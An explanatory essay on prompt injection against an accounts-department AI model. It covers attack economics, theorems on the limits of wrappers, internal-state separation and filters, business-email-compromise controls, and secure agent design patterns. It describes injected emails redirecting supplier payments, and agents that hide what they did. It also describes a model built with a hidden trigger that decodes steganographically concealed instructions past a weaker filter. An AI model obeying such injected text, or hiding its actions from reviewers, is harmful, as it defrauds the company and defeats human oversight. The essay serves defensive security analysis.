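Sending an injection is worthwhile for an attacker when *pG* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, *G* is the gain from a success and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a redirected supplier payment is worth $20,000. At a success rate of 0.1%, each email earns the attacker $20 on average. If an email costs one cent to send, the attack stays profitable until the success rate falls to one in two million. Developing the attack adds to the cost, but the attacker can spread that expense over every company they write to.

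The company can estimate its own losses in a similar way. If it receives *N* hostile emails a year, each success costs it *V*, and it recovers a fraction *r* of the money, then its expected annual loss is

*N* × *p* × *V* × (1 − *r*)

If a company receives 500 hostile emails a year, 0.1% of them succeed, and each success costs it $20,000 with no recovery, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. Many companies could budget for that. Recovering 80% of the money would reduce the expected loss to $2,000.

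The company cannot treat *p* as a constant. If an attacker finds a reusable text that works half the time, the same 500 emails could redirect 250 payments, worth $5 million. The company would presumably notice before it lost that much, but its losses would then depend more on how soon it noticed than on the average failure rate in any test. An insurer covering many companies that use the same assistant would face all their claims at once.

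How many attempts an attacker gets depends partly on the application. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection, so a company that investigates suspicious emails can stop an attack early. Investigating works less well if the attacker sends just one email to each of many companies, or practises elsewhere first.

Whether the company can undo the harm depends on the action as well as the model. If injected text spoils a summary of a public web page, the reader can open the page and check. If the assistant only drafts replies, a clerk can correct a draft before it goes out. The company cannot undo a theft of prices, because nobody can make the recipient forget them. It can cancel a scheduled payment, but only until the money leaves.

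A waiting period before payment therefore makes a higher failure rate tolerable only if someone uses it to check the payment. The clerk cannot rely on the assistant's summary, because the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected usually hid what the agent had done. Without an independent check, the first warning may come weeks later, when the real supplier asks why it has not been paid.

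The accounts department could reasonably accept current failure rates for sorting mail or drafting replies to routine questions, provided the assistant can't send anything out unreviewed. No failure rate measured so far is low enough to let the model alone choose the bank account for a payment, because the prize is large, each attempt takes little effort, and the money is hard to recover.

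## Has complete protection been proved impossible?

Experiments can measure how often a defence fails, but they can't settle whether a perfect defence could exist, so researchers have tried to do that with mathematics. The three most relevant results are from 2025 and 2026. Each covers a particular kind of defence, and much depends on whether real applications meet its assumptions, so the question is more open than the abstracts alone might suggest.

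### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

A wrapper is a program that rewrites each prompt before passing it to the model. The accounts department might use one to remove suspicious sentences from emails. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no wrapper can have three particular properties at once.

Let *X* be the space of possible prompts, *f*(*x*) a score for how dangerous the model's response to prompt *x* is, and *τ* a threshold. A prompt is safe if *f*(*x*) < *τ*. A wrapper is a function *D* from *X* to *X* that rewrites prompts. It is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites. It is utility-preserving if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < *τ*. It is complete if every rewritten prompt is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < *τ* for all *x*. The theorem applies when *X* is connected (all in one piece), *f*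 is continuous, and *X* contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with *f*(*x*) = *x* and *τ* = 0.5. A utility-preserving wrapper leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999. Its outputs therefore approach 0.5 as the prompts do, and if the wrapper is also continuous, its output at 0.5 must be 0.5. That output scores 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. The general proof works the same way. The safe region does not contain its edge, but a continuous wrapper that leaves the region unchanged must leave the edge unchanged too.

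A wrapper that sends every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 is complete and utility-preserving, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. A continuous wrapper can come very close to meeting both conditions. For example, *D*(*x*) could be the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. This wrapper fails only at 0.5, where the score equals the threshold but does not exceed it.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harmless if behaviour at the threshold is benign. Suppose the score is the probability that the assistant pays the stranger, and the company sets the threshold at one in a million. The basic theorem then guarantees only that the probability stays at exactly one in a million for some prompt.

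They also prove stronger results under extra conditions. If the score changes at a rate of at most *L* and the rewrites at a rate of at most *K*, a prompt at distance *d* from the fixed point still scores at least *τ* − *LKd* after rewriting. In the example, the wrapper can lower a score of 0.51 only to 0.49. For a whole region to stay above the threshold, the score must rise steeply from the edge but change much more slowly in the direction the wrapper moves prompts. This can't happen on a line, which has only one direction.

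Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a map of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses. The map had 82 filled cells, arranged by how indirectly a prompt asked for something harmful and how much authority it claimed. They simulated a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. However, nobody would choose that wrapper, and on the same map a discontinuous wrapper that could make prompts jump far enough left no unsafe cells. Because the prompts asked for harmful content, the experiment tested jailbreaking rather than prompt injection.

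Continuity is hard to apply to text, because a prompt is a string of tokens and there is no string halfway between "pay" and "delay". A set of separate strings is not in one piece, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores, and that the theorem holds for every such surface. This is correct, but the point where the wrapper fails may then lie between strings and match no email that anyone could write.

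The paper therefore adds a result for finite sets of prompts, which does not require continuity. Suppose a complete wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns a hostile email *u* into a safe text *v*. Since it also leaves *v* unchanged, both prompts produce the same output, so the wrapper loses information. The accounts department could accept this loss. Its wrapper could replace every hostile email with the same notice that a message had been removed, and keep the original in a log for investigators. The difficulty is recognising hostile emails, which the trilemma does not address because it allows *D* to be any function, however hard to compute.

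Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The logic is sound, but Lean cannot check whether the definitions fit real defences. The paper excludes many of these, including training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on outputs, human review and filters that reject prompts. A classifier that blocks every email above a certain score jumps in the same way as the wrapper that sends everything from 0.5 upwards to 0.

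### Telling from inside the model who wrote a passage

The trilemma is about what a program in front of a fixed model can do, while *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* is about the model itself. Its argument starts from how reliably anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the numbers the model computes.

Let *P* be the distribution of these internal states for trusted text and *Q* the distribution for untrusted text. The total variation distance between them is

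TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|

where the sum runs over all possible states *z*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, any method of guessing the source from the state has an error rate of at least ½(1 − TV).

Suppose there were only three possible states:

| Internal state | Share of trusted text | Share of untrusted text |
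|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 90% |

The distance is ½(0.9 + 0 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the error rate is at least ½(1 − 0.9) = 5%. State A always means trusted text and state C always means untrusted text. State B occurs 10% of the time and is equally likely for both kinds of text, so a guess is wrong in half of those cases. An attacker would try to write text that produces the same states as trusted text. If the two distributions became identical, no method could do better than random guessing.

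The formula is a standard result in statistics, but its relevance here depends on whether the distributions overlap inside a real model. They clearly do at the input, where a word has the same embedding whoever wrote it. The paper found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. But a model's actions depend on its internal states after many layers of processing, and the paper only assumes that the distributions overlap there.

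Its supporting measurement does not establish one. The paper used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the states that system prompts and user messages produced in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference was largest in an early layer and smaller near the output. However, maximum mean discrepancy depends on how close the states are to each other, whereas total variation depends on whether they coincide. If trusted text always produced even numbers and untrusted text always produced odd ones, the two groups would lie close together without overlapping.

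Theory also gives reason to doubt the assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last position in a standard model with randomly initialised weights, and that this remains true after ordinary training. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

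The same sentence could come from either the clerk or the stranger. The application would put it under a user tag if it came from the clerk and under a tool tag if it came from the stranger. These are different prompts, and an outsider can't forge the tags. By the theorem, the states at the last position differ, so someone who could read them exactly could in principle recover the sentence's source. With correct tags, the two distributions would not overlap, so the lower bound on the error would be zero.

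The model may still make poor use of the difference. In the role probes of Ye and colleagues, for example, style had more effect than the tags. The difference between two states can also be too small to affect the next token, and rounding the numbers to save memory can erase it.

Other measurements show only partial separation. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five ways of detecting injections from the internal states of two models. The best method gave an injected prompt a higher score than a harmless one about 84% of the time on one model and 94% on the other. They also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of these, the model explicitly noted the risk but still took an action that did not guard against it. Recovering a text's source is therefore not enough to make a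 model act on it safely.

### Does the theorem describe prompt injection?

The paper's main theorem concerns a property it calls semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. If *s* is the trusted instruction and *u* and *u*′ are two versions of an email with the same meaning, the model must make each control decision with the same probability whether *s* is followed by *u* or *u*′. For example, it should treat an invoice the same way in plain English as in base64.

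The proof relies on the huge number of ways to encode one message, since developers can train on only finitely many of them. Untrusted text is part of the input from which the model computes tool calls, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat an unfamiliar encoding like a familiar one. Training therefore cannot guarantee the property for every encoding.

The last step goes further and concludes that the property fails, which does not follow. A thousand tests cannot prove that a program sorts every list correctly, but the program may still do so. Similarly, a model that had learned never to request a payment would make the same payment decision for every encoding, however few examples it had seen in training. The proof does support the useful conclusion that good results on a finite set of attacks do not guarantee protection against all the others.

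Semantic-faithful control is also different from resistance to prompt injection. If the accounts assistant obeys the stranger's email in plain English, in base64 and in every other form, it has semantic-faithful control because its decisions don't depend on the encoding, but it still pays the stranger. An assistant that pays genuine invoices in plain English but refuses to process any in base64 lacks the property, although attackers gain nothing from that.

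The paper's own experiment illustrates the gap. The experiment tested five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The injected text changed the length and wording of the refusals, which the paper takes as evidence that untrusted text reaches the relevant calculations. The paper concedes that these changes do not strictly violate its property, because both models still refused.

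The theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, or that block attention between them. It also does not cover systems in which outside software authorises tool calls. The paper counts ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens, as an early example of the separation it recommends. But some attacks on ASIDE succeeded, so a design that the theorem does not cover is not necessarily secure.

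### Hiding a message from a weaker filter

Many companies use a small classifier that takes little compute to run to screen text for a larger model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove a limit on such filters. Their result concerns harmful prompts in general, but the same problem arises when a filter screens an email before an assistant reads it.

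The filter must be much faster than the model. If it were equally powerful, the company could use it in place of the model, but would then need a way to keep the filter itself safe. The filter must also accept ordinary prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that, for at least one language model, there is a way to generate harmful prompts that no such filter can reliably distinguish from innocent ones.

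The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little work to create but a long calculation to solve. In the best-known version, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, and the solution is the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with *r* and square it *t* times, one squaring after another. The creator can use the primes to shrink the exponent first.

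With the primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. Take *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The creator, who knows the primes, can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the creator only has to work out 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large *t*, the creator's shortcut remains quick, but cryptographers believe that nobody else can avoid the squarings.

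The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that decrypting it requires the solution to such a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like a string of random bits. The attacker then hides these bits in prose by using them to make the choices that a text-generating program would normally make at random, for instance between "Dear" and "Hello". The resulting email could be an ordinary note about delivery dates. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the email is practically indistinguishable from innocent text.

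The theorem requires a large gap in running time between the filter and the model. If the model can take *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model could take a trillion steps, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover much stronger filters, in which the attacker and the model share a secret key or the attacker encrypts the instruction with the model's public key.

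The main limitation is that Ball and colleagues built the model specifically for the proof. It contains a procedure for finding hidden bits and solving puzzles. They admit this may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses once thought artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. Their result is a strong warning to anyone who puts a filter in front of a model they don't trust, since someone could have built a hidden trigger into the model. It does not prove that the attack works on an ordinary model.

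The theorem also requires innocent prompts to vary a great deal, because the message is hidden in that variation. An email has plenty of room for a hidden message, but a form that accepts only an invoice number and an amount has very little.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that examine the model's output, and this one holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan with a subtle flaw. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, therefore does not extend to every check on what a model does. For example, software can easily check whether a requested payment goes to an account on the company's verified list.

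### Is the flaw inherent, or a result of training?

None of these proofs rules out a useful language model that resists every injection. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that "we honestly don't know if it's possible" to make a model immune when it takes trusted commands and untrusted inputs through the same channel. They think nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from training. They say overconfidence and eagerness to please result from training choices, but they expect that resistance to prompt injection will need fundamental scientific advances.

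The same essay also calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", which claims more than the evidence supports. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* more cautiously conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a different argument for impossibility, which is that attackers can make a forbidden action look legitimate in its context.

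Inadequate training clearly accounts for part of the problem, since recent models resist far more attacks than older ones with the same basic design. Stronger attackers have still succeeded, which is consistent with either an inherent flaw or training that can still be improved.

### What the proofs leave possible

The theorems rule out some promises a vendor might make. A smooth rewriting program that never alters a safe prompt can't keep every output below a danger threshold, at least when prompts form a connected space. Training on a finite list of attacks can't by itself guarantee resistance to other attacks. A vendor also can't promise that a text filter that uses little compute will protect a customer regardless of which model the customer uses.

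These results do not rule out exact control over particular actions. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when it is possible. They first consider a guard that passes or blocks finished outputs. If the model can produce any string of text, an error-free guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether an output violates it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, because an algorithm that could decide this for any program could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

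This limit is less severe in practice. Real models have a maximum output length, so only finitely many outputs could break a rule, and a perfect guard exists in principle even if nobody knows how to build it. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum on a guard's average error. A guard might make mistakes only on very rare outputs, although an attacker could still look for them.

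No algorithm can tell from the text of every possible program whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor that watches a program run can stop it when it tries to delete one. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can enforce a ban on specific actions without error. Somebody must list the banned actions in advance, and the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one before it takes effect.

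For the accounts department, the banned action would be a payment to an account outside the verified set *V*. The monitor looks up the account number from each tool call in the list and blocks the payment if it is not there. This check does not depend on who wrote the email, how they encoded it or whether the model followed the injected instructions, so none of the three impossibility results applies. Building a useful agent around such checks is a separate problem, and some rules cannot be enforced by this kind of comparison. If the department wanted to ban emails that reveal one supplier's prices to another, the monitor would have to interpret each email before it was sent.

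## How do organisations get secure results from people who can be deceived?

A software check can stop payments to unverified accounts, but a person first has to verify each account, and a fraudster can deceive that person. Accounts departments had this problem long before they used language models. Typically, a fraudster poses as a regular supplier and emails a clerk to say that the supplier has changed banks. If the clerk believes the email and updates the records, the next payment meant for the supplier goes to the fraudster.

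### How often people fall for it

This is a kind of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as a colleague or business partner, sometimes using that person's hacked account. Victims reported 24,768 cases to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per case, according to the center's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Only investment fraud cost victims more. The fraud is well established, with losses of $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. These totals leave out victims who never complained and attempts that staff caught, so they don't show how often a clerk who receives such an email believes it.

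Many employers train staff to recognise phishing, which is deceptive email meant to make the reader open a harmful link or reveal a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Over eight months in 2023, the employer sent each of them one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. An employee failed the test by clicking its link.

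The employer had randomly assigned employees to five groups. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, clicking opened a training page, which was either static text or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about the email the employee had just fallen for.

On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once, so many employees who had ignored earlier fakes fell for a later one.

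Few employees paid much attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who did not, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The employer also required an annual security course, but Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken it and how likely they were to click.

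Clicking a link is a smaller mistake than sending money, and most of these employees did not work in accounts, so 30.8% is not an estimate of the share of clerks who would pay a fraudster. Some earlier studies found larger benefits from training, but mainly with laboratory volunteers, who spent much longer on it. The experiment is still strong evidence that attackers can deceive many people who have had ordinary workplace training, so a company that wants a guarantee of security has to assume that somebody will believe the email.

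### Limiting what one person can do

By 1975, computer scientists had set out two design principles that apply equally well to an office. Under *least privilege*, every program and user has only the permissions that the job requires. Under *separation of privilege*, a sensitive operation needs two keys held by different people or programs. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, so deceiving or corrupting one keyholder is not enough to open it.

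Suppose three people handle supplier payments. A mail clerk reads the emails and enters invoices, a records clerk maintains the list of suppliers' bank accounts, and a manager releases the payments. The mail clerk has no permission to edit the list or release money, so a mail clerk who believes the fraudulent email can only pass the request on to the records clerk. Least privilege limits the damage the mail clerk's mistake can cause, although it doesn't make the clerk any better at spotting fraud.

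Accountants call this arrangement separation of duties. In 1987, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed making it part of computer security. They thought earlier research had concentrated on secrecy, to suit the military, and neglected integrity, which matters more to businesses. Integrity means that data stay correct and that nobody changes them improperly. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their policy consisted of separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

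A well-formed transaction is a fixed procedure that provides the only way to change certain data and always leaves them consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping is the traditional example. A bookkeeper enters each supplier payment twice, once as money leaving the bank and once as a reduction in what the company owes, and the two sets of entries must balance.

The department can apply the same idea to bank details by leaving the account number off its payment form. The clerk picks a supplier, and the software takes the account from the list. Nobody can then redirect a payment just by copying an account number from an email into the form. But this guarantees only that payments match the list. If someone has put the fraudster's account on the list, the software will pay the fraudster, and the books will show no discrepancy.

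Software can enforce the separation of duties as well. With a paper payment form, each person signs in turn, and the next person can see whose signature is missing. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) described a general mechanism for computers that closely resembles these paper controls. The software could record who last changed a supplier's account and refuse to let that person release the next payment to it.

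### Calling the supplier back

Dual approval, a common form of separation of duties, guarantees that two different people agree to a payment before it is sent, but not that either of them is right. If the records clerk and the manager both decide by reading the same email, a convincing email may deceive them both. They need evidence from a source that the email's author does not control.

Companies can check an emailed payment request by telephone. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* advises them to phone anyone who requests a payment by email, to verify changes to bank details, and to consider having two people sign off on transfers. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) also recommends confirming account changes through a second channel. First Hawaiian Bank's *Scam Protection* specifies calling a number already in the company's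 records, which matters because a fraudster can put their own number in the email.

The stored phone number needs the same protection as the bank account. Otherwise a fraudster could write in March to say that the supplier has a new phone number, and in April to say that it has a new bank account. The clerk would then follow the rule and call the fraudster. The FBI therefore advises companies to verify changes to contact details as well.

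A clerk who must call the supplier back no longer has to judge whether the email looks genuine. Even if the clerk believes it, the supplier will say on the call that it has not changed banks. The guarantee comes from the procedure rather than the clerk's judgement, and it holds as long as the email does not persuade the clerk to skip the call.

The procedure still depends on people in other ways. Someone has to make the call, the number on file has to be right, and the person who answers has to know the supplier's real account. A criminal who has taken over the supplier's phone line as well as its email could confirm the false details. If nobody answers, the clerk has to leave the old account in place, because treating silence as agreement would give no protection.

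Suppose the department requires two calls. The records clerk calls the supplier before changing an account, and the manager calls again before releasing the first payment to the new one. The outcome depends on who believes the email strongly enough to skip a call:

| Who believes the email and skips any call they should make | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mail clerk | The records clerk calls, the supplier denies the change, and the account stays as it was |
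| Records clerk | The list now contains the fraudster's account, but the manager's call exposes the fraud before any money leaves |
| Mail clerk and records clerk | The manager's call still exposes the fraud |
| Mail clerk and manager | The records clerk's call still stops the change |
| Records clerk and manager | The payment goes to the fraudster |

The department can therefore withstand any one mistake, and some pairs of mistakes. It would lose much of this protection if the manager read only the records clerk's note of the call. A records clerk who had called the number in the email would honestly write that the supplier had confirmed the change, and the manager would approve the payment.

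The FBI's loss figures can't show how much these controls help, because they leave out frauds that a phone call stopped and don't separate victims who had such rules from those who didn't. The case for calling back rests mainly on reasoning about what an email's author can control.

### The arithmetic of a second check

If two people check a request, a fraud gets through only if both miss it. When *A* is the event that the first person misses it and *B* the event that the second does, the probability is

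P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Suppose two people check for fraud, and each misses 5% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, the second person misses only 5% of the frauds that got past the first, so together they miss 5% × 5% = 0.25%. But if the frauds that deceive the first person are unusually convincing, the second might miss half of them, and the pair would miss 2.5%. If both always make the same mistakes, the pair misses 5%, the same as one person alone.

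The phishing experiment gives a rough idea of how far people's mistakes coincide. The average failure rate across the ten emails, weighted equally, was 12.6%. If the mistakes of two randomly chosen employees were independent, both would click 1.6% of the time. However, both receive the same email, and some emails deceive far more people than others. Squaring the failure rate for each email and averaging the results gives a 2.5% chance that both click. An attacker who always sent the vacation-policy email would deceive both employees 9.5% of the time, about six times the rate for independent mistakes.

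Even this calculation assumes that the choice of email is the only thing linking the two employees' mistakes. Colleagues who share habits, or who ask each other whether an email looks genuine, are likely to both be fooled more often. A second check made by phone is more independent because it relies on different evidence.

The general idea of getting reliable results from unreliable parts goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956. One of his methods gives the same input to three copies of a machine and takes the majority answer. If each copy errs independently with probability *η*, and the component that takes the majority fails with probability *ε*, the final answer is wrong with probability

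*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If each copy is wrong 5% of the time (*η* = 5%) and the vote counter is perfect, the error rate falls to 0.73%. If the counter fails 1% of the time (*ε* = 1%), the rate is 1.7%. As von Neumann noted, a system like this can't be more reliable than its last component. For copies whose errors may be related, he could guarantee only that the error rate would not exceed *ε* + 3*η*. Even with a perfect counter, that limit is 15%, three times the error rate of a single copy.

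Von Neumann got around the limit set by the last component by carrying every signal on a large bundle of wires and counting it as a yes only if nearly all of them agreed. In one example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes had to run for eight hours between errors. If its parts failed once in 200 operations, he estimated that the design would need about 14,000-fold duplication, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. No office could hire clerks on that scale, so it makes more sense to give the last step to something that rarely fails, such as software that refuses to release a payment without two recorded approvals.

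The rule for combining several people's answers also affects honest suppliers. Suppose each checker approves 5% of fraudulent requests and rejects 2% of genuine ones, and that all their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Fraudulent requests approved | Genuine requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 5% | 2% |
| Two people must both approve | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| Two out of three must approve | 0.73% | 0.12% |

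Requiring two people to agree stops more fraud than relying on one person or a majority of three, but it also holds up more genuine requests. A majority of three stops more fraud and holds up fewer genuine requests than one person does, but it takes three people's time.

All these figures are optimistic, because a fraudster chooses the input, just as someone attacking a model does. Von Neumann assumed that each part fails with a fixed probability, whatever its input, an assumption he called unrealistic even for machines.

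### Limiting the loss and getting money back

Some controls still work even if everyone believes the email. Suppose the software pays no more than $5,000 a day into any account that has changed in the past month. If the real supplier complains after ten working days, the fraudster has received at most $50,000. But the fraudster could impersonate several suppliers at once, so the company also needs a limit on the total paid into all recently changed accounts. Genuine invoices will sometimes exceed these limits, and someone then has to approve an exception.

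The company loses less if it discovers the theft sooner. An audit log records who changed the account, who approved the payment and which number each of them called. The software should write the log automatically, and the people it describes should not be able to edit it. Investigators can use the log to find the step that failed and check whether the same fraudster has changed other accounts, although it does not prevent a theft.

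Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records that should agree. To detect a redirected payment, the department would have to compare its books with a statement from the supplier, which would still list the invoice as unpaid. As with the phone call, the useful evidence comes from someone the fraudster does not control. The most familiar kind of reconciliation, which compares the company's books with its bank statement, would not reveal the fraud, because the books would show a $20,000 payment to the supplier and the bank statement would show $20,000 leaving the account.

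The company can then ask its bank to recall the money. In 2025, an FBI team that helps banks freeze stolen funds handled 3,900 fraud cases of all kinds, involving thefts of $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million, or 58% of the money. The recovery rate for fraud victims in general is probably far lower, because the frozen money equals only about 3% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year. Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it.

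One of these recoveries depended on an earlier victim's report. In March 2025, a property buyer in Missouri received an email that appeared to come from the title company, and sent over $1.3 million to a fraudster's account. The FBI got the account frozen. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, and the city's bank was able to recall the transfer.

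### How the controls fail

Separation of duties fails against collusion. A records clerk and a manager who plan a theft together can add an account and pay it, and each can record a call they never made. Changing who approves which payments makes this harder, because the clerk can't be sure that a willing manager will handle the request. An outside fraudster can get the same result without a conspiracy by deceiving both people, who then have no guilty secret that might come out.

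Approvers in a busy office sign requests without reading them more often than its rules would suggest, because the rules only require a signature. Suppose the second approver examines one request in five and misses 5% of the frauds among those. That person catches only 19% of the frauds that reach them. If the first clerk misses 5%, the two together miss about 4% (5% × 81%), compared with 0.25% if both examined every request. The log would look the same in both cases. Requiring the approver to enter a detail that only the supplier could give over the phone would at least show that a call had taken place.

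Fraudsters also try to get staff to bypass the controls. The FBI describes criminals who use an executive's authority to pressure employees into handling a transfer quickly or secretly. A clerk told to hurry has a reason to skip the call, and one told to keep the transfer secret has a reason not to involve a second person. If the chief executive can waive the rule by email, so can anyone who convincingly impersonates them. The company can prevent this by having the payment software enforce the rule for everyone. Real emergencies will still occur, but fraudsters will target an emergency procedure that requires fewer checks than the normal one.

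The checks also take time. Suppose the department handles 2,000 payments and 20 changes of bank details a month, and a call takes 15 minutes. Two calls for each change would take 10 hours a month, while one call for every payment would take 500. The department therefore saves a lot of time by verifying an account when it changes and letting software compare later payments with the verified list. Suppliers who really have changed banks may still have to wait for their money until somebody reaches them by phone. If a manager waives the call to spare a supplier that wait, a fraudster can avoid the check by posing as a supplier who can't wait.

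## Can a system stay secure when the model inside it has been deceived?

The rule about calling suppliers back protects the company even when the clerk believes the fraudulent email. Designers can protect an application the same way, by assuming that the model will follow any instructions in the stranger's email and using ordinary software to limit the consequences.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees, so they look for more limited agents that can.

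David C quotes a shorter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. Once a language model has read somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can email the accounts department but can't look up invoices or schedule payments, so an assistant that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to do those things either.

Taken literally, the rule would stop the assistant from paying any invoice it had read, because even an honest supplier has no right to schedule payments from the company's bank account. To get invoices paid, the designer has to separate the component that reads emails from the one that makes payments, and control what passes between them.

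The controlling software must check every action, be impossible for an attacker to alter, and be small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) takes these conditions from the reference monitor, a concept from the 1970s.

### Giving the model fewer choices

The simplest design removes a capability, as Willison advises for the lethal trifecta. If the accounts assistant has no payment tool and only prepares drafts, a stranger who deceives it can only make it write a bad draft. With this design, a clerk has to check and send every payment.

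Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an action-selector pattern, in which the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A clerk could type "pay invoice 4417", and the model would turn this into a request that ordinary software carries out with the account on file. Emails never reach the model, so they can't influence it. But the model can't read invoices either, which was the main reason for using a model.

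In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of steps before it reads any outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can change the email's contents.

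This gives little protection when the plan already contains a dangerous step. The accounts assistant would plan to fetch the emails, read the invoices and schedule the payments. The stranger could not make it email a price list to an outside address, because the plan has no such step. But the assistant takes the account numbers from the emails, so the stranger could still redirect a payment by supplying a different account number.

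### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the latest supplier email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the output as $VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then requests that the controller display $VAR2. Throughout, the privileged model refers to the email by its variable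 name and never receives its text.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to sort an email into a fixed set of categories, the controller can pass on the answer after checking that it is exactly one of them. An attacker can still make the model choose the wrong category, but can't use that choice to deliver an instruction.

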